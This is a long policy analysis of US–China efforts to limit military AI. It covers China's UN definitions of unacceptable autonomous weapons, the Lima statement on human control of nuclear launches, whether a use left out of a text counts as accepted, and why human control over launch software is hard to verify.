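China has set out its views on military AI in more detail than the Shenzhen readout suggests, mostly in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In April 2018, its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A position paper that month listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

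- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. A weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A ban on such weapons would therefore restrict China very little. The definition does not cover the tank-hunting drone if it can distinguish a tank from a bus or if a commander can recall it.

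In a 2022 working paper, China used the list to divide weapons explicitly into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Weapons with the five characteristics are unacceptable. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war and remain under human control, which in the paper's explanation includes people being able to suspend them at any time. This division goes further than the Political Declaration or any of the REAIM texts, but the United States has not adopted China's proposal.

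Some weapons also fit neither category. A missile that picks its own target, cannot be recalled and attacks only warships doesn't meet the description of an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it, but it also doesn't have all five characteristics of an unacceptable one. The paper says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons are not limited to those five, so Beijing could later put the missile in either category.

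The working paper also affects the reading of the Shenzhen readout. If "human control" requires only that people can stop a system, the tank-hunting drone meets that requirement as long as its recall link works. Under Bessent's broadest wording, the drone breaks the rule because no human takes part in the decision to attack. Both governments could therefore promise to keep humans in charge while building their forces to different standards.

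Outside the weapons talks, Chinese documents are more general. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked major powers in particular to be prudent and not to seek "absolute military advantage". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, repeats the call for prudence. In a passage on how developers should build trustworthy AI of any kind, it also states that AI should always remain "under human control", nearly the same words as in the Shenzhen readout. Xi was therefore most likely repeating an established Chinese principle in Shenzhen, which makes it less likely that he was discreetly referring to a new military rule.

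China's arms control white paper of November 2025 includes military AI among the newer subjects that need international rules, and favours writing those rules at the UN. On nuclear weapons, it repeats China's long-standing position that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. Chinese officials have not proposed the same sequence for AI, but on both subjects they are concerned that equal rules can benefit whoever is already ahead.

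### Why Beijing may see American limits as a trap

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said, in the same interview where he described the military rule, that American AI labs had to keep their lead. A suspicious official in Beijing could conclude that Washington wants both to slow down Chinese AI and to restrict how the Chinese armed forces use it.

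The dispute over forums adds to the suspicion. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026) includes the position that major countries should not own AI. In July, China hosted the signing of an agreement for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). A month later, a journalist asked Lin about a reported American plan to tell partners in a US-led AI initiative that they could not also belong to "duplicative" ones, and he replied that China opposed "camp-based confrontation", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Beijing may therefore see any text that Washington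 drafts as an attempt to recruit for the American camp, whatever the text contains.

There may also be a military reason. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. An army with that worry has more reason to want software that plans and decides, and to resist a rule that puts those officers back in charge. But the Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control over the armed forces, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that acts without orders, so Xi's repeated calls for human control may be sincere.

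This explains China's distance from the Political Declaration better than it explains China's silence on Bessent's rule. The Declaration came from Pentagon policy and asks states to publish information about how they carry it out, which is riskier for a country that relies on secrecy to hide its weaknesses. A rule that humans must take part in major operations would apply equally to both armed forces and require neither to publish anything. If China had accepted the rule in private, fear of a trap would be a weak reason not to confirm it.

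### The American objection to global rules

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. The administration had made a similar argument at the UN in 2025.

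The case for this position is that the United States leads in AI and would have the most to lose from common limits. A global body would give China and many other governments influence over what American companies may build. If some of those governments ignored the rules, the United States would have slowed itself for nothing. Bessent made the related argument on CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, was to stay ahead of them.

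This objection is compatible with the rule Bessent described. A promise that a human will take part in launching a major operation limits generals without restricting what American companies build, and it needs no international body. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the rule.

The two governments have nearly opposite preferences about the form an agreement should take. China wants broad principles that every country negotiates through the UN, while the Trump administration prefers an understanding between two leaders with as little text as possible. Neither preference rules out a shared rule on human involvement, but each makes it harder to write one down. The 2024 Lima statement worked because both governments were willing to publish one sentence.

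### A first step or a hidden disagreement

Supporters of vague agreements think governments need them as a starting point. ABC News reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the crisis mechanisms and talks between officials announced in September as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A leader's general remark can help with this by giving officials permission to negotiate details they could not have raised on their own. The Lima statement followed two years of American attempts to obtain something more ambitious.

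Critics worry that an undefined word lets each government believe the other has accepted its definition. They would then discover the disagreement during a crisis, when each is likely to mistake it for bad faith. On this view, the Shenzhen understanding could be worse than having no understanding, because without it neither government would expect the other to keep a human involved.

A Cold War episode supports both views. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for light long-range missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans published their own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light ones it replaced. American critics accused the Soviets of cheating, although they had not broken any definition they had agreed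 to. Negotiators did not settle the matter until 1979, when they defined a heavy missile as one that weighed more at launch, or could carry more, than the SS-19.

The vague word gave the negotiators a starting point, but building on it took seven years, and the vagueness damaged trust in the meantime. They also had a signed text and a standing commission for disputes about compliance, whereas the Shenzhen understanding has no published text. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could serve the commission's purpose if officials used it to work out what "major" and "involved" mean, but neither government has announced that it will be used this way.

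Supporters are therefore right that an understanding like this is worth having as a subject for talks. But it is too early to threaten punishment for breaching the Shenzhen understanding, because a government that punished a breach today would be enforcing its own definitions against a rival that has not clearly accepted the rule.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may well take up most of their time, since they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions and political changes in Washington could also strain relations. The Shenzhen meetings produced little on weapons of any kind. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin there, and the three agreed only on general language about nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s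 Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). The best evidence of progress from Miami would be a sentence on human involvement in conventional operations that appears in both governments' readouts.

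## Whether leaving a use out of a document amounts to accepting it

The Lima statement is still the only rule on a specific military use of AI that both the United States and China have published. Someone hoping to build a deterrence regime on it could argue that one rule is enough. On this argument, Biden and Xi singled out the decision to use nuclear weapons, so they must have accepted the uses they left out, such as logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and targeting aids. The texts would then divide military uses into one that is forbidden and others that are accepted.

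Leaving something out of a rule is better evidence that it's allowed when the writer seems to have considered it. If a park sign reads "No dogs on Sundays", a visitor can reasonably bring a dog on Monday, because whoever wrote the sign was evidently thinking about when to let dogs in. But a visitor can't conclude from a "No dogs" sign that goats are allowed, since nothing on it suggests the writer considered goats.

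### What the inference assumes

The inference from silence needs four claims to be true:

- The texts forbid machines to decide on nuclear use.
- The drafters considered the other uses and could have forbidden them too.
- They left those uses out because they accepted them.
- A government that accepted a use in this way will not punish it later.

The Lima statement and the Blueprint for Action support the first claim, but the final Political Declaration and Pathways to Action have no nuclear clause. If omission meant acceptance, the governments that endorsed those two texts would have accepted machines that launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France endorsed Pathways four months after repeating their promise of human control at the UN, and nobody thinks they had changed their minds. So omission does not generally mean acceptance, and anyone who infers acceptance from what the Lima statement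 omits has to explain why that statement is different.

Biden and Xi probably had other military uses in mind. In the American readout, the sentence after the nuclear statement is about weighing the risks of military AI and developing it prudently. Because that sentence is a warning about those uses, it is poor evidence that the two leaders accepted all of them. They also probably could not have forbidden more, since the United States had spent two years trying to get a broader commitment on nuclear weapons alone.

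That difficulty weakens the third claim, because silence is evidence of acceptance only if objections would probably have shown up in the text. Let a be the chance that a text omits a use when the rival accepts it, and b the chance that it omits the use when the rival objects. If acceptance and objection were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the rival accepts an omitted use is

a ÷ (a + b)

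Suppose the parties are equally likely to accept a use or object to it, and would leave a use they accept out of the document 95 per cent of the time. In a long treaty meant to cover everything they object to, they might leave out only 10 per cent of the uses they object to, so an omitted use would have a 90 per cent chance of being accepted. In a one-sentence statement that took years to agree, most objections would go unmentioned. If 90 per cent of them did, an omission would raise the chance of acceptance only from 50 to 51 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, but the Lima statement is clearly closer to the second case.

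### The Lotus principle and acquiescence

What lawyers call the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever no rule of international law forbids, seems to fit this argument well. It comes from a case that began in August 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, and Turkey replied that it needed only the absence of a rule against it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six and found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed," the judges wrote.

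Under the Lotus principle, an army that forecasts its fuel needs with AI acts lawfully. But deterrence depends on what rivals will tolerate, and they often don't tolerate lawful acts. In 1962, no treaty prohibited Cuba from hosting Soviet nuclear missiles, but the United States still surrounded the island with warships and prepared to invade.

Some lawyers think the principle is too broad even within the law. When the International Court of Justice used similar reasoning about Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2010, Judge Bruno Simma objected that the law can leave a subject unaddressed. He wrote that an act might be tolerated without being permissible, let alone desirable.

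The doctrine of acquiescence comes closer to supporting the inference that an omission is acceptance, because it treats a state's silence as consent. The leading case concerns Preah Vihear, a temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. French officers drew a map that put the temple in Cambodia, and the Thai government received it in 1908, asked for more copies and raised no objection for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the map. Silence binds a state only if the state knew what the other side was claiming and the circumstances called for a reply.

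Neither condition is easy to meet for military AI. China cannot acquiesce in classified software it doesn't know about. When the Pentagon describes a targeting program in public, it is not claiming a right against China, so Beijing concedes nothing by staying quiet. The temple case also involved a different kind of silence, because Thailand failed to answer an open claim, whereas Biden and Xi left a subject out of a joint sentence.

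A government could deliberately create conditions in which silence suggests acceptance. If Washington published a list of military AI uses that it considered acceptable for both countries and invited China to object, several years of Chinese silence would be some evidence that China accepted those uses.

### Schelling on tacit bargaining

A better argument for the inference starts from what rivals expect of each other rather than from law. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described tacit bargaining, in which two sides who cannot or will not negotiate still settle on a limit because one option stands out to both. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with that person. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

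Schelling thought that limits in war could arise in the same way. Armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had plenty of it. Everyone can recognise a limit of "no gas", but allowing a little would lead to arguments about how much and where. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb Chinese territory beyond the Yalu River, and China did not attack American bases in Japan.

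The line between a person and a machine deciding to launch nuclear weapons is conspicuous in Schelling's sense. The line between a program that ranks 20 targets and one that picks the best three is less obvious. If the United States and China were to limit military AI without a full agreement, one would therefore expect them to limit only its use in nuclear launch decisions. This argument works even if Biden and Xi meant nothing by what they left out. It also fits their countries' behaviour so far, since both have openly bought military AI for years and neither has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's logistics software.

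But a conspicuous limit does not restrain what happens within it. The limit at the Yalu River kept the Korean War from spreading, but south of the river the two armies did their best to destroy each other. Both armies also learned where the limits were by watching each other fight, whereas much of what armed forces do with AI is not visible to other countries.

The United States has acted against China over uses that no text forbids. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, one of its stated reasons was that China could use them to improve military decision-making, planning and logistics. An export restriction is much milder than sabotage, and the United States would probably have imposed it for other reasons anyway. But the restrictions stayed in place after Biden and Xi met in Lima, so a Chinese official would still have been wrong to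 assume that using AI for logistics was safe from any American response.

### Treaties that state what they allow

Governments that want to protect an activity can write the protection down. Three arms control treaties do this in different ways.

| Text | General rule | What it expressly allows | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No chemical weapons | Listed purposes, in matching types and quantities | Declarations and inspections |
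| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them | Peaceful nuclear energy | International inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | No deployed defences against long-range missiles | Two sites per side, later one | Satellites |
| Lima statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison because chemicals, like AI models, have both harmless and harmful uses. Chlorine cleans drinking water and can also kill soldiers. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical falls outside the definition if its owner intends it for one of the listed "purposes not prohibited": peaceful work such as medicine and farming, protection against chemical weapons, military purposes that do not rely on the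 chemical's toxicity, and law enforcement. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose. A few grams of nerve agent could be for testing gas masks, but ten tonnes could not. For permitted purposes, no state may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents.

Even this list left room for argument. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Members of the convention did not decide until 2021 that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. Governments can disagree about far more when there is no list than they did in those 19 years over the words "law enforcement".

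Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state keeps its promises on nuclear weapons. It does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Iran has long argued that the right covers enrichment, and American governments have disputed this.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not mention reactors that power warships. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Supporters pointed out that the NPT restricts nuclear explosives, not ship reactors, and that standard inspection agreements have a clause covering nuclear material used for military purposes the treaty does not forbid. China objected that the plan violated the treaty's purpose. It therefore refused to treat the omission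 as permission, even though that reading had much stronger support in the documents than any similar reading about military AI has in the 2024 Biden–Xi statement.

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying defences against long-range missiles, except at two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one site each. Leaving a site out of the exceptions meant that it was forbidden. The interceptors around Moscow were close to a tolerated project in the full sense, since American satellites could count them and Washington had agreed to them in writing.

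The negotiators also planned for future technology by agreeing to discuss specific limits if either side developed missile defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers. The two governments still quarrelled in 1985, when the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed much more testing of such systems than earlier administrations had thought, and the Soviet Union rejected the new reading. But both could argue from the same signed text, and they had a commission in which to do it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

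In all three treaties, the permission is clear because it either limits a broader rule or preserves a right alongside that rule. The Lima statement contains no broad ban on military AI to which logistics or targeting could be an exception, and it grants no right to either. It also sets no limits like the quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention or the cap on interceptors in the ABM Treaty, which would help a rival judge whether an activity had gone beyond what was permitted.

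Defenders of the AI texts could argue that software changes too fast for a list, and that models cannot be counted by satellite, as interceptors can. These problems are a good reason to sort uses by purpose, as the chemical treaty does, because "maintaining vehicles" will still describe a use when today's models are obsolete. They do not justify treating a document's silence as a substitute for a list.

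### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

The closest real test of whether leaving a use out amounts to accepting it is a commitment Barack Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The commitment was non-binding, like the Lima statement, and both governments published it. It covered only that use of hacking and left out ordinary espionage between governments.

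The omission appeared to amount to acceptance. That summer the United States had disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from the agency that manages federal employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" for the operation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had shown that American agencies carried out the same kind of operations abroad, and the US government did not want to stop.

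Before the 2015 US–China cyber agreement, American officials had for years publicly distinguished spying for national security from stealing for companies, and both governments had long practised the first. People therefore did not have to infer from the agreement's silence how the two governments treated national-security spying. Washington and Beijing have no comparable record of public statements and established practice for most military uses of AI.

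The part of the agreement that the two leaders wrote down is harder to assess. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye studied 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 intrusions by these groups since early 2013, including 182 into networks in the United States. The number of active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

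The agreement cannot explain the whole fall, because the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye considered the agreement one of several influences, and there are at least four other explanations:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control.
- Public reports had exposed Chinese operations, which made them less useful.
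- The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in 2015 was preparing sanctions.
- The hackers had become harder to detect, or civilian intelligence had taken over work from the army, so that FireEye missed more of it.

The threat of sanctions may well have produced both the agreement and part of the decline. That would be encouraging for deterrence, since a clear line and a credible threat seem to have worked together for a while. But in December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies. American officials called this a breach of the 2015 commitment, and China denied it.

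The US response to ordinary espionage is more direct evidence against the inference that leaving a use out of a document means accepting it. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into US telephone companies and collected call records, including those of people in politics. The 2015 text had left out this kind of state espionage, but in January 2025 the US Treasury still imposed sanctions on a Chinese company over the intrusions. Washington had tolerated ordinary espionage only up to a limit that no document stated, and China could learn where that limit was only by crossing it.

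### Uses that governments openly dispute

Governments are still debating some of the omitted military uses of AI elsewhere, so leaving them out of a document does not amount to accepting them. For example, the Lima statement does not mention autonomous weapons, but the members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2014.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, prepared a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. On 5 September 2026, after a long argument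 over definitions, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

States discussed what to do with the text at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, which is close to saying that the law allows whatever it does not forbid.

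Because the convention works by consensus, the result was a compromise in which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Swiss officials, whose country's ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complaining that technology is "moving faster than diplomacy". The conference ended on 21 November, a day after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on television. The American positions are compatible, since a private understanding is not a treaty, but there was plenty of evidence that leaving autonomous weapons out of the 2024 statement had not settled the issue.

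Votes in the General Assembly support the same conclusion. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), which covers the committee stage, reports that the resolution warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The resolution called on the experts to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations, so states could vote for it without endorsing a ban. On a similar resolution in 2024, Russia voted against and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

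Governments also disagree about targeting aids and decision support. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. It led to the informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a discussion of the Maven Smart System, software that had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions about killing people. They agreed on none, and Russia opposed all binding measures.

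These disputes are better evidence about acceptance than about deterrence. Austria will not sabotage an American data centre over targeting software, so its objections do not raise q, the chance of a response to a state that has held back. The position of a capable rival matters much more, and China's is mixed. China supports a ban on a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons. Geo News quotes a list of key opponents of negotiations from the advocacy group Lex International, which includes the United States but not China. So the two governments publicly disagree at least about whether a binding ban should exist.

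### Endorsed, tolerated, disputed and unaddressed uses

The word "accepted" blurs situations that a rival needs to distinguish. A use is endorsed if both governments have approved it in a text. It is tolerated if each government knows that the other does it and does not treat it as grounds for a deterrent response, whether or not it approves of the use. It is disputed if governments openly disagree about whether to ban or restrict it. It is unaddressed if they have neither taken clear positions on it nor established a practice that would reveal their positions.

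| Use | Status | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that warns planners of a hospital near a target | Endorsed, but only as a purpose | Both governments endorsed the Call to Action, which recognises that AI may reduce harm to civilians | Neither approved a particular system |
| Logistics forecasting | Tolerated | Armies do it openly, and neither government has called for a ban | US chip restrictions cite Chinese military logistics |
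| Analysis of satellite photographs | Tolerated | Both countries have photographed each other from space for decades | The same software might find mobile missiles |
| Targeting aid that ranks vehicles for an officer | Disputed | Proposals for a ban at the June 2026 talks | Beijing's own view is unclear |
| Tank-hunting drone that attacks without approval | Disputed | The UN talks on autonomous weapons | China's proposed ban might not cover it |
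| Cyber defence | Unaddressed | No US–China text separates defence from attack | A tool that finds flaws in one's own network can find them in a rival's |

The placement of logistics is based on what governments do and what their officials promote. For example, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records that in May 2023 Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart told a disarmament conference in Geneva that AI could improve logistics and help commanders avoid harming civilians. Cyber defence is less clearly harmless than logistics, because a program that searches a power company's network for weaknesses could also search a foreign network, and an outsider who found it running would have trouble telling whether its purpose was defensive.

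A use can also move between these groups. Governments tolerate satellite analysis while it counts fixed silos. If it became good enough to track every mobile launcher, a rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate and start treating it as a threat. Public endorsement offers some protection against this, because a government would have to contradict itself to punish a use it had approved, whereas it can stop tolerating a use without telling anyone.

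The Lima statement mentions none of the six uses, which fall into four different groups. The distinctions between them come only from other texts, votes, remarks and practice. A rival that relied on these omissions would have as much reason to expect tolerance for the tank-hunting drone as for the logistics forecaster.

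## Whether a rival could see that a rule on human control was broken

If Washington and Beijing agreed on which military uses of AI to forbid, each would still need a way to find out whether the other was complying, which is the third premise. The Lima rule on nuclear launches is a good test because both governments have published it. It is also close to the hardest kind of rule to check from outside.

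### Silos and software

Builders need months to dig a missile silo, they bring cranes and fences, and the silo stays where it is. In 2021 American researchers found about 120 new silos in the Chinese desert using commercial satellite photographs.

Human control consists of procedures that set who has to approve an order, in what sequence, and what the software does if nobody answers. At a command post, for example, two officers might have to confirm a launch order before the system transmits it. If a programmer added a setting that skips the confirmation after 60 seconds without a reply, a satellite photograph would show no difference, because the building, antennas and officers would be the same. The government could leave the setting off for years, switch it on in a crisis and switch it off again afterwards, so an inspector who found it off one day would learn little about whether it would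 be off the next.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that outsiders cannot see how a country has programmed an autonomous system but can see how it behaves. Behaviour gives some clues about human control. If a drone keeps finding and attacking new targets while jamming blocks its radio link, for example, no operator is approving the attacks. But a rival gets this evidence only once the system is fighting, which is far too late for a rule on launching nuclear weapons.

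### The inspection trade-off

Inspectors could in principle look at the software and the procedures. Governments often refuse to let them because, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains, inspections that reveal enough to make cheating risky also reveal things that would help the inspecting country in a war.

The argument comes down to two limits. Let t be the chance that monitoring catches a breach. The monitoring side needs t to be at least some minimum, t₁, or the other side will be tempted to cheat. The inspected side cannot let t rise above some maximum, t₂, because the access needed for anything higher would teach its rival so much that the rival would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

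t₁ ≤ t₂

If Washington needed a 70 per cent chance of catching a breach and Beijing could safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent, no inspection plan would satisfy both. (These numbers are invented.)

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Cold War talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once the two sides could count silos by satellite.

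The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because those missiles were small and moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

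According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the forbidden thing is small, can be produced quickly and at many sites, resembles permitted things and is close to other secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates the problem of resemblance with a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023). Missile silos are easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

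Nuclear command systems do badly by all these measures. To confirm that software could not launch missiles alone, inspectors would have to study the code, the crews' instructions, the communication links, and what happens when the leadership stops answering. They would then know which links to cut, how long an order takes to arrive, and who may launch if the leader dies, all of which would help an enemy planning to destroy the leadership before it could retaliate. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. An inspector checking the nuclear part could therefore also learn how the United States would run a conventional war.

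The factory sensor worked because banned and permitted missiles differed physically, but a launch system with the 60-second setting may differ from one without it by only a few lines of code.

A refusal to admit inspectors to nuclear command posts would also prove very little, because an honest government would keep foreigners out just as a cheating one would. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both protected him and concealed weapons programmes. Senior American officials took this as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, and that Saddam feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

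Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, argues that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification. Daley's example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which required inspections. Coe and Vaynman would answer that domestic opponents have so much influence because the trade-off is usually severe. The disagreement hardly matters for nuclear command systems, since politicians and generals would both have strong reasons to refuse.

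### Why governments wait to make rules

Secrecy also affects when governments try to agree on limits. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) asks why states rarely restrict weapons before anyone has them. Canfil argues that a country with a lead keeps its technology secret so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for each side to judge the other's progress. The leader assumes it is comfortably ahead and sees no reason to bargain. By the time it learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually already emerging or in service. Only a leader that suspects its lead will be short has a good reason to seek limits early.

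Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* on a related obstacle, which is that governments want to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology.

The Lima statement restricted automated launch before either country was known to have such a system, but neither country wanted one. Canfil's argument applies better to the software that assesses warnings and drafts options. Neither government knows how much of this work the other has automated, so neither can tell whether a stricter rule would restrict its rival or mostly itself.

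### What one warning sign is worth

Without inspections, a government has to rely on signs such as a defector's story, an intercepted message or a suspiciously fast response in an exercise. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one such sign should change the government's mind.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Beijing has secretly let software make launch decisions. Suppose also that American intelligence would have a 60 per cent chance of picking up a sign of this if it were true, and a 10 per cent chance of picking up a similar sign if it were not, because defectors lie and analysts make mistakes.

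Now imagine 1,000 such situations. Beijing has broken the rule in 50 of them, and 30 of those produce a sign. It has kept the rule in the other 950, and 95 of those produce a sign as well. Of the 125 signs in total, only 30 point to a real breach:

30 ÷ 125 = 24%

The sign raises the probability of a breach almost fivefold, but Beijing has still probably kept the rule. A second sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 65 per cent if it was independent of the first. Two reports that trace back to the same officer should count as one sign.

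Real evidence can be just as ambiguous. Early in 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. China denied it, and the international body that monitors the test ban could not substantiate the charge, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). A worldwide network of instruments monitors the ground for the shaking that a nuclear test causes, but no comparable network exists for changes in launch software.

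### When to respond

Whether 24 per cent is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the rival has broken the rule, W the cost of punishing an innocent rival, and L the loss that a response would prevent if the breach is real. (Here p and L have different meanings from those in the deterrence inequality.) A government that responds risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. One that does nothing risks p × L. Responding is the better choice when

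p × L > (1 − p) × W

Adding p × W to both sides and dividing by L + W gives

p > W/(L + W)

If p is 24 per cent, a response makes sense only if L is more than about 3.2 times W. The table applies the formula to three responses, again with invented numbers.

| Response | W | L | Respond if p is above | After one sign (24%) | After two signs (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation in private | 1 | 10 | 9% | Respond | Respond |
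| Impose sanctions | 20 | 20 | 50% | Wait | Respond |
| Sabotage the rival's launch software | 400 | 100 | 80% | Wait | Wait |

In the last row, the risk of nuclear war makes both L and W enormous, so it does not by itself lower the threshold. A country that found someone interfering with its nuclear command system might conclude that an attack was about to begin. Suppose nuclear war would do 10,000 units of harm, sabotaging an innocent rival has a 4 per cent chance of causing one, and leaving a real breach alone has a 1 per cent chance. Then W is 400, L is 100 and the threshold is 80 per cent. If the war would do a million units of harm instead, W and L would both be a hundred times larger and the threshold would be the same, because it depends on the relative chances that each course starts a war. The formula makes sabotage look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that sabotaging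 a guilty rival would start a war too.

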